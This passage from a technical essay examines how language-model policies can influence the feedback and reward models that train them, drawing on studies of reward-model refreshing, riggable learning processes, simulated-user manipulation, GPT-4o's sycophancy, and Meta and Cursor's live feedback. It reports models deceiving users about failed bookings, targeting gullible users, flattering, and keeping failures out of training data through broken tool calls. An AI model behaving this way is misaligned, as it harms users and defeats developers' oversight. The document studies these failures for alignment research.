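Shapira and colleagues show that policy training changes the trait's share in proportion to the same product, $b(1-b)$. In the simplest case, the reward model adds a fixed bonus $\Delta$ for the trait, and the trait is unrelated to the rest of the score. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of the trait, $b/(1-b)$, by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table assumes that $\Delta=\beta$ and that each round starts from the previous policy, which is also the reference for the penalty.

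| Rounds of training | Share of answers with the trait | Share of random pairs that are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The trait takes over even though the bonus never grows and no round gives the policy credit for its effect on the next round. After five rounds, new comparisons test the trait about a sixth as often as they did at the start. The trait would also be slow to remove. If raters turned against it and the next reward model subtracted $\Delta$ instead of adding it, one round of training would lower the trait's share only from 0.97 to 0.93.

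The formula applies to each prompt separately. If a policy always shows the trait on 20% of prompts and never on the others, its overall share is 0.2, but no pair is mixed. The chance of a mixed pair also depends on how developers choose pairs. In *Alignment Tampering*, each pair consisted of the best and worst of four answers. If answers with the trait always ranked higher, the pair would be mixed whenever the four answers included both kinds. The probability of this is $1-b^4-(1-b)^4$, which is 0.59 when $b=0.2$ and 0.19 when $b=0.95$. Choosing pairs this way produces more mixed pairs than random sampling, but every mixed pair then favours the trait.

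### Five rounds of refreshing

The researchers also refreshed the reward model four times. Each time, they added comparisons from the best policy so far and then trained again from the initial model. The table shows how the pool of comparisons changed.

| Round | Only the chosen answer biased | Only the rejected answer biased | Both biased | Neither biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 0.12% | 3.12% | 55.55% |
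| 2 | 28.52% | 0.08% | 34.38% | 37.03% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 0.06% | 49.69% | 27.77% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 0.06% | 59.41% | 22.22% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 0.04% | 64.52% | 18.56% |

The bias spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four and much more slowly in round five, but the win rate also improved more slowly in round five. The researchers call this a trade-off between bias and quality and attribute it to the strong link between the two.

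The pool began with 5,120 pairs and grew by 2,560 at each refresh, so the percentages also indicate what each new batch contained. In every new batch, both answers contained the word in at least 90% of pairs. Across the whole pool, only about six to eight pairs had the word in just the rejected answer, even as the pool grew to 15,360, so the four refreshes produced almost no labels against the word.

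The researchers attribute the slower spread to the falling share of pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased, but that can't be the whole explanation. Of the mixed pairs, in which only one answer contained the word, more than 99% still favoured it. The ideal reward model that Shapira and colleagues analyse would be affected by the direction of that preference but not by the mixed pairs' share of the pool. A real reward model trains on limited data, so a few thousand mixed pairs may have less influence when there are many other pairs. The pairs in which both answers contained the word may also have taught the reward model to recognise quality separately from the word, but that should have helped the win rate, which improved more slowly. The reward model may also have got worse at grading the initial model's outputs, which made up a shrinking share of the pool.

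### Reward models built to ignore irrelevant traits

*Alignment Tampering* also tested three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns in the data. InfoRM is meant to discard information that doesn't help predict the label. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds artificial pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, so that irrelevant traits appear more evenly among winners and losers.

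With WARM, PPO raised the share of biased answers to 1.00 and the win rate above 0.9. InfoRM kept the share to 0.59 at most and RRM to 0.67, but their win rates reached only 0.64 and 0.70. With all three methods, bias and win rate rose together in best-of-$N$ sampling.

These failures make sense given the data. InfoRM is unlikely to discard the word "AI", because the word predicts the labels very well. On pairs with similar content, InfoRM scored the version with "AI" higher 87.0% of the time, more often than the standard reward model did. After RRM added its artificial pairs, pairs with "AI" only in the chosen answer were still more than twice as common as pairs with it only in the rejected answer.

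Developers could also look for the pattern directly. *Alignment Tampering* tested this by sampling 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checking whether they fell into two groups with different rewards. The test flagged 50 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but more than half of the 50 were false alarms. Because it relies on contrast between answers, the test would probably miss a bias that had already spread to all of them. The researchers' summary of the paper concludes that prevention probably requires breaking the link between quality and the unwanted trait, whether in the outputs, the labels or the policy training.

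### Whether such links arise naturally

One objection to the experiment is that the researchers built the link between the word and answer quality into the model. In the main version they also made the link very strong, since answers without the word were often unhelpful or unsafe. Few ordinary policies would tie a single word to such a large difference in quality, and the paper leaves open whether the effect emerges in standard training. However, the share of biased answers still tripled when answers with the word were only slightly better, which partly meets the objection.

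Length is the best-documented natural example. Detailed answers are often better, and also longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training raised the average answer of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A method that rescaled the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so much of the added length was unnecessary for the improvement.

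Answers can also get longer over repeated rounds of training. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for four rounds on comparisons between its own outputs, without deliberately introducing any bias. Its answers averaged 1,409 characters before these rounds. The average rose to 1,709 when a fixed external reward model supplied the labels, and to 2,412 when the labels came from the policy's own probabilities. The mix of styles and other features in the answers also drifted.

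Answer length grew more in the run that used the policy's own labels, as it would in a feedback loop, but the two runs also used different training settings. Neither run updated a reward model with human labels. A third method, which kept the original mix of preferred features, produced answers of 1,187 characters that scored better on the benchmark after adjusting for length.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that nobody planned. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for its playful style tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions also spread to outputs without the personality. Later models trained on model-written examples that contained them, and GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than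 its predecessor, although it never launched with the personality.

This shows that an irrelevant habit can pass to later models along with a rewarded style. But the examples entered training through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI mentions comparisons only as another possible route.

Agreement with the user works somewhat differently, because raters may like agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user stated a false belief and, for each, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-$N$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so the existing correlation between agreement and reward often favors correcting the user. They suspect, but haven't tested,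 that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as Anthropic's workers did in their chats, since that person may share the false belief.

Developers who notice one of these links can penalise the trait, but policy training may then exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias without another taking its place.

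## When the policy can change the feedback itself

In the experiments with the word "AI", the raters judged the answers sensibly, but the reward model still learned their preferences incorrectly from the pairs they saw. A policy can also change what raters say about a pair, for example by hiding a mistake or changing a user's mind. A better reward model might still infer the raters' preferences from badly chosen comparisons, but labels that the policy has influenced may not reflect those preferences at all.

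### A child who asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting to maximise it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking brings reward more easily in this example, so the child gets 10 with the banker reward function and 1 with the doctor one. The table shows how likely the child is to end up with the banker reward function under three sets of beliefs about the parents.

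| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

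A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the expected learned reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Write $h_m$ for what has happened so far and $h_n$ for the complete sequence of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, for every $h_m$, this sum is the same for all policies $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,R$$

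An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The environment $\mu$, which here means how the parents would answer, fixes the probability of each reward function, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n)$$

The first row of the table meets this condition because either parent reveals the same fact, but the second row doesn't because the parents can disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker reward function while this case is still possible, so the probability of "banker" in this case must be 1. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor reward function, so that probability must also be 0. The choice of parent therefore changes the outcome whenever the parents disagree, even though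 it makes no difference on average.

In the third row, the child chooses the reward function. A child who wants as much reward as possible asks the mother, even if asking her earns one point less than asking the father under either reward function, because 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an optimal agent never does it if the process is unriggable. The policy that gave clumsy health answers also gave up a point to obtain a reward model that gives higher scores.

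Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a small grid. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south, and every step cost 0.1. The father stood closer than the mother, but the researchers treated her answer as correct. An agent that asked neither parent kept an even mixture of the two reward functions.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Reward it expected | Reward by the mother's answer | Best possible by the mother's answer |
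|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent wasted four steps getting an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided the question because the answer would have replaced a mixture under which the money was worth 5 with a reward function under which it was worth nothing. A policy could likewise benefit from keeping certain outputs away from raters if it could predict that the raters' labels would lower its later scores.

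These agents chose their behaviour to maximise the reward function they would eventually learn, so the fourth premise held by design. Whether a process is riggable depends only on how the reward is learned. A policy can gain by steering a riggable reward model, but ordinary updates may give it no credit for doing so.

### Unriggable but still open to manipulation

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that an unriggable process may not be safe. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a point if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides.

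The swap leaves each reward function with a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent playing white gets its point when white fails to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then play badly. Developers who compared the average learned reward function between games with and without the swap would find no difference, because the manipulation changes only which reward function goes with which side.

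Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same observation probabilities and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions has one fixed result, is always large enough.

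The chess example shows why the condition is necessary. If the only possible environments are "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails", heads would have to correspond to one reward function when the agent swaps and the other when it doesn't. An uninfluenceable process can't do that. A larger set includes environments where the result of the toss depends on whether the agent swapped, which makes it possible to assign a reward function to each environment and get the averages right.

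The counterpart may need strange reward functions. In the second row of the first table, it assigns 1.5 times the banker reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor one when both parents say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two when they disagree. Because the expected reward functions match, the best behaviour is also the same, and the chess player would still lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process can therefore still lead to behaviour that nobody wanted if it assigns the wrong reward functions to the environments.

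### Choosing comparisons when raters stay the same

To apply this to a refreshed reward model, start with an ideal case. The raters have a fixed reward function $R$, which is a fact about the environment. The reward model begins with a probability $P(R)$ for each candidate and updates it by Bayes' rule, using a correct model of how labels depend on $R$. The policy $\pi$ chooses the outputs but knows nothing about $R$ that the reward model doesn't. If $D$ is the labelled data, the average probability that the reward model gives to $R$ after the refresh is

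$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[P(R\mid D)\mid\pi\big]&=\sum_D P(D\mid\pi)\,P(R\mid D)\\&=\sum_D P(D\mid R,\pi)\,P(R)\\&=P(R)\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses Bayes' rule, and the third holds because the probabilities of all possible datasets add up to 1. The result does not depend on the policy, so no choice of comparisons can shift the expected learned reward. This ideal refresh is also uninfluenceable, because the comparisons only reveal what the raters already preferred.

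For example, suppose the reward model assigns a 60% probability to raters preferring short answers. Given a short and a long answer, raters would choose the short one 90% of the time if they prefer short answers and 20% of the time if they don't. The reward model therefore predicts a 62% chance that they choose the short answer. Its 60% would rise to 87% if they chose the short answer and fall to 16% if they chose the long one. The average of these two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each choice, is still 60%.

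The trick with clumsy health answers wouldn't work on this reward model. If it has learned that raters reject clumsy writing, it predicts that the clumsy answer without citations will lose. The loss is then weak evidence about citations, because the answer would have lost even if raters didn't care about them.

An uninfluenceable process can still give a policy an incentive that extends past the refresh, because the policy can affect how much the reward model learns. Suppose the next policy earns a point for matching the raters' preferred length. It would write short answers and expect 0.60 points without the comparison, but could follow the updated belief and expect 0.86 with it. A policy trained on later reward would therefore have a reason to supply the comparison, even if that slightly reduced its current reward. The incentive is to produce informative outputs, not to push the reward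 model towards a chosen answer.

The argument also depends on whose probabilities we use to calculate the expected change. If the policy has already learned that raters prefer long answers, it predicts that this comparison will lower the reward model's 60% to about 30% on average. A policy that scored better with short answers would then have an incentive to avoid the comparison, like the agent that took the money without asking. Averaging over the reward model's uncertainty would hide this incentive.

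### Where real reward models depart from the argument

Bayes' rule protects the reward model only if one of its candidates is correct. In the worked example about detail, raters labelled every reply correctly, but the reward model was too simple to fit their labels. The weight it learned for detail therefore depended on how much detail the policy included, which makes the process riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' terms.

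Ordinary reward models are far more flexible than that, but they train on limited comparisons and usually end up with one set of parameters instead of tracking every explanation that fits. The biased comparisons from the Qwen model led the reward model to favour the word "AI", although its rater did not. A Bayesian with a good model of raters would have stayed unsure whether the word or answer quality explained the labels, and might have assumed from the start that the word mattered little. In practice, a policy can therefore shift a refreshed reward model just by changing which outputs raters compare.

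A policy that alters the raters' judgement breaks a different assumption, that there is one fixed $R$ to learn. A user may answer the same question differently before and after a persuasive conversation, just as the child's two parents may answer it differently. If the reward model learns from the user's latest labels, the policy can influence which answer the reward model learns. A more flexible reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would learn the changed preference more accurately.

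Deception lies between the two cases. A user who believes a false claim that her flight is booked may have unchanged preferences, but her approval is mistaken. A reward model that allowed for what she couldn't see would give this approval less weight. The standard formula for comparisons assumes that labels depend only on the outputs' scores, so it treats her approval as evidence of quality. In the earlier calculation, flattery raised the labels in the same way, and only training on later reward favoured it.

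One response is to define the reward by what people wanted before the policy could affect them. If the reward model learns those preferences without the policy's involvement, the policy can't influence the result. But Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that trains on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them.

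Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is likely to be riggable almost whenever people can modify it while it is running. An uninfluenceable process requires developers to work out much more in advance, and they refresh reward models largely because they can't do that.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn when some users approve of harmful replies. The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. In each iteration, the latest version talked to simulated users, played by other language models that rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then trained the model directly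 on them before the next iteration.

They created four types of conversation, each lasting one or two turns.

| Setting | When simulated users gave high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The reply supported a harmful wish, such as drinking | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | The reply didn't reveal that the booking had failed | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
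| Advice | The user had tried something risky and enjoyed it | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
| Politics | The reply agreed with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training found harmful replies through random variation in what the model wrote, without any special search method, and reinforced the replies that users rated highly.

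Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as to their values. In most of these settings, the model exploited the way users already gave feedback. In the advice setting, it came closer to changing the feedback itself, because its first reply affected what the user did next and therefore how the user rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers scored each conversation by its average rating and trained on all the replies in it, so the first reply got credit for the later rating.

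In that small example, the return covers more than one step but doesn't extend past a refresh. There was no reward model to retrain, and the language models playing the users had fixed parameters. Each conversation began with a new simulated user, so a model gained nothing in later iterations by changing one. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to influence ratings within a conversation, but it can't test whether a model aims to influence them beyond that conversation.

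The researchers also did exploratory runs with longer conversations, of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they attributed the result to a weak optimisation method. The result is therefore poor evidence that longer horizons are safe.

### Targeting a few users

Most people wouldn't approve of a therapist who told them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Only users described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rated harmful replies highly. The independent users gave higher ratings to helpful advice.

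Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The original setup gave the model a description of what kind of person the user was. The effect didn't depend on words such as "gullible", and the model could also learn to target users without that description. When the remaining clues were subtle, it had difficulty doing so in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.

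User feedback is riskier than ratings from paid annotators in one respect, because a model can learn to tailor its tricks to the person giving the feedback. A user's messages reveal something about the person who will rate the reply. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a particular answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Anthropic's crowdworkers were less protected by this because they chatted with the models they were judging.

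A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to score a harmful reply highly when the prompt suggests a susceptible user, while its average behaviour across all users might still look normal. Collecting more comparisons from the whole population wouldn't remove the problem, because susceptible users' labels would accurately record what those users approve of.

### Attempts to fix the feedback

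One remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every iteration. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it could make a harmful model look safer. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on those tests were no different from the original model's, even without the added data.

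Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried three versions of this filter, based on either a simple instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale for harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best across all the settings.

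In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Training then favoured a less obvious trick, raising doubts about the trip (for example, by mentioning bad weather) so that the user might give up before finding out about the error. The judge missed many of these replies. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed the filter.

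These failures matter for refreshed reward models too. Filtering comparisons with a fixed judge changes which kinds of influence get into the data, and training can then favour the kinds the judge doesn't recognise. The simulations don't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, made the booking tool fail every time, and let risky actions improve later ratings. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users rewards harmful replies.

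### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

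OpenAI's update also changed memory and how the model used recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes and the user ratings together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the shift worse. Memory may also have increased sycophancy in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

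OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before release. Most automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive response from users. It had therefore used user approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, which made the release decision a poor check on the training.

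OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the ratings directly or trained a reward model to predict them. It also doesn't say whether it retrained any reward model on outputs of the sycophantic version. Nothing in its account suggests that the model was trying to change future training. If agreeable replies raised the current reward, ordinary updates would have been enough to make them more common.

### Live feedback at Meta and Cursor

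In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe a system that does use a reward model. They trained the reward model on a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would react with a heart. Users gave only about one heart for every thousand messages, so the team increased the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same weights for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the heart prediction.

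| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often sent hearts at the end of a conversation. Through optimisation, the model learned to create such moments itself. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing, and both optimised versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

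Ordinary policy updates explain this, since the existing reward model already gave goodbyes a high score. Han and colleagues trained that reward model on past reactions and don't report retraining it on replies from the optimised versions. Retraining could have strengthened or weakened the link between goodbyes and high scores, depending on whether users sent hearts to the extra goodbyes or ignored them. The experiment shows a policy exploiting its reward model and changing what users do, but doesn't show whether those changes would have affected the next reward model.

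Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, updates its models much more often and rewards them directly for how users respond. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how this works for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

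$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Cursor's Tab model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect data for the next update. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

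Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. The company turned users' responses into rewards and used them to update the model's weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released new versions as often as every five hours. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% compared with the earlier model, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

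Composer also learned to keep some of its failures out of the training data. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but ordinary updates could produce them without any plan. An update that makes a penalised failure less likely leaves more probability for other outputs, including broken calls that are never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

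In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. In both cases the policy benefited in the same update, so neither is evidence that it was aiming beyond the current round. But the broken calls show that training can teach a policy to keep its failures out of the data. If a pipeline for refreshing a reward model discarded malformed outputs in the same way, its raters wouldn't see those failures either.

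Users of Tab and Composer could play a role similar to that of a reward model, since neither system has a separate one to steer. If a model's suggestions gradually led programmers to accept careless edits, later versions would get more reward from the same people. But Tab's training credits each suggestion mainly for the response it gets, so it wouldn't favour an early suggestion for how it changed users weeks later.

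### Tests and rewards that last longer

Comparing versions on live users could add the selection that ordinary updates lack. Han and colleagues assigned each user at random to one of three versions. In a long test like this, each version would keep the same users and benefit from any change it caused in them. Picking the version with the most hearts would then favour influence on users as well as good replies. Moving users between versions during the test would weaken the link between a version and the changes it caused, as context swapping did in simple environments, but the developers would learn less about how each version affects people over time.

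Longer-term feedback could have a similar effect without selection. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Han and colleagues name retention and trust among the signals they would like to explore next. Such signals could discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but they could also reward a model for making users more dependent on it.

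Suppose developers train a reward model to predict whether a user will still be active two weeks after a reply. Each policy update would use only the current score, but that score would estimate the reply's effect on the user two weeks later. Training could then favour replies that change users over time, even if no update ever used rewards from after the reward model was next retrained. The policy would still have no incentive to change its next reward model, but any lasting change in its users would affect the labels used to train that model.

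## Freezing, replacing or accumulating reward data

Developers can stop a policy from influencing its reward model by collecting comparisons once, fitting one reward model and never updating it. Freezing the reward data this way makes the first premise false, but it also leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected for as long as the policy trains against it.

### Exploiting a reward model that never changes

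*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an early result from Ibarz and colleagues, who froze the reward model from their best Atari training run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the frozen reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. The new agent was exploiting errors in a reward model it had not helped train.

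Leike and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains, so that they can notice and correct loopholes. But they also listed interfering with the feedback that trains the reward model as a way to tamper with a reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model and trained other reward models on its labels. Since the gold model could score any output, they could follow true utility throughout training. Under reinforcement learning, the policy's gain in gold score fits the formula

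$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. A policy has therefore lost everything it gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

Larger policies gained less from this training but overoptimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence, so it can keep a policy close to its starting point but doesn't make the reward model's errors less harmful.

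*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model, fitting it to win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. It is less clear how much extra data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

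### Four rounds of refreshing

Wolf and colleagues used the same kind of setup to study refreshing. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the raters. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some tests, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

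In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. When the researchers refreshed the reward model and restarted the policy from its original weights each round, the gold score in round four stayed positive even at high divergence, and the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores. But the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every setting. Some of the disagreement between the two sets of scores was also not visible in the averages. Their full distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

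The experiment tested three ways to combine the comparisons: keep every batch, keep only the newest, or sample equally from all batches, keeping the total at 1,000. Keeping every batch worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling was slightly better than using only the newest batch.

By round four, however, the accumulated pool held 4,000 comparisons and each of the other two held 1,000. Much of accumulation's advantage may therefore come from having more data, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain it. Sampling and replacement used the same amount of data, and the difference between them was small. Accumulation also makes each round's reward model take longer to train than the last.

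The second choice was how to combine reward models from different rounds. The policy could train on the newest model's score, the average score across all the models, the lowest score from any of them, or the score from a single model with averaged parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by round four the results came close to those from accumulating all the data.

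Finally, they compared restarting from the original policy, continuing from the latest one and starting from a blend of parameters:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}}+\eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

A larger $\eta$ keeps more of what the policy learned in the previous round, and $\eta=1$ means continuing from the latest policy. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust option, but it discards useful learning. Blending improved steadily on average but couldn't recover runs that had overoptimised badly.

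Policies that continued from the latest weights did worst. Their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, even though policies that restarted improved every round with the same data sampling method. A better reward model therefore didn't undo the damage an earlier one had caused. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied during long training, which leaves fewer alternatives for the new reward model to reinforce.

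### How much of the data the newest policy supplies

These choices also change how much influence a policy has. If every batch is the same size, the newest policy in round $k$, $\pi_{k-1}$, supplies none of a frozen set, all of a replaced set and $1/k$ of an accumulated set.

| Round | Frozen set: newest policy | Replaced set: newest policy | Accumulated set: newest policy | Accumulated set: all policies after $\pi_0$ |
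|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The steering term shrinks in roughly the same proportion. If the reward model minimises the average loss over $k$ batches, only the newest batch's loss, $L_k$, depends on the newest policy's parameters $\theta$. The fitted reward model then responds to the policy as

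$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\frac{1}{k}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L_k$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. If that loss curves about as sharply as the newest batch's own loss, the policy has a quarter as much effect on the reward model in round four as it would if the developers discarded the old data.

But accumulated comparisons stay in the pool. A batch added in round four makes up a quarter of the data in that round, a fifth in round five, and a tenth in round ten. Its shares from rounds four through ten add up to about 1.10. Under replacement, the same batch makes up all of the data for one round and none afterwards, a total of 1. Accumulation therefore weakens the incentive for a process that counts only the next round's reward, but may not weaken it for one that counts reward over many rounds.

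The policy's share of the data can also understate its influence on how the reward model scores a particular trait. If the newest policy is the first to cite web pages, its batch supplies every label that bears on citations, whether that batch is 25% of the data or all of it. But if older comparisons already test a trait thoroughly, a new batch may hardly change the trait's score.

The data also isn't independent just because the newest policy supplies a small share of it, since most of the rest comes from earlier versions. If every trained version flatters raters, flattering outputs make up 75% of the accumulated pool by round four. Restarting the policy from its original weights doesn't remove those outputs from the pool, and in *Alignment Tampering* the built-in bias spread despite such restarts. Freezing the data after several refreshes has the same limitation, because the final reward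 model has learned from earlier policies' outputs.

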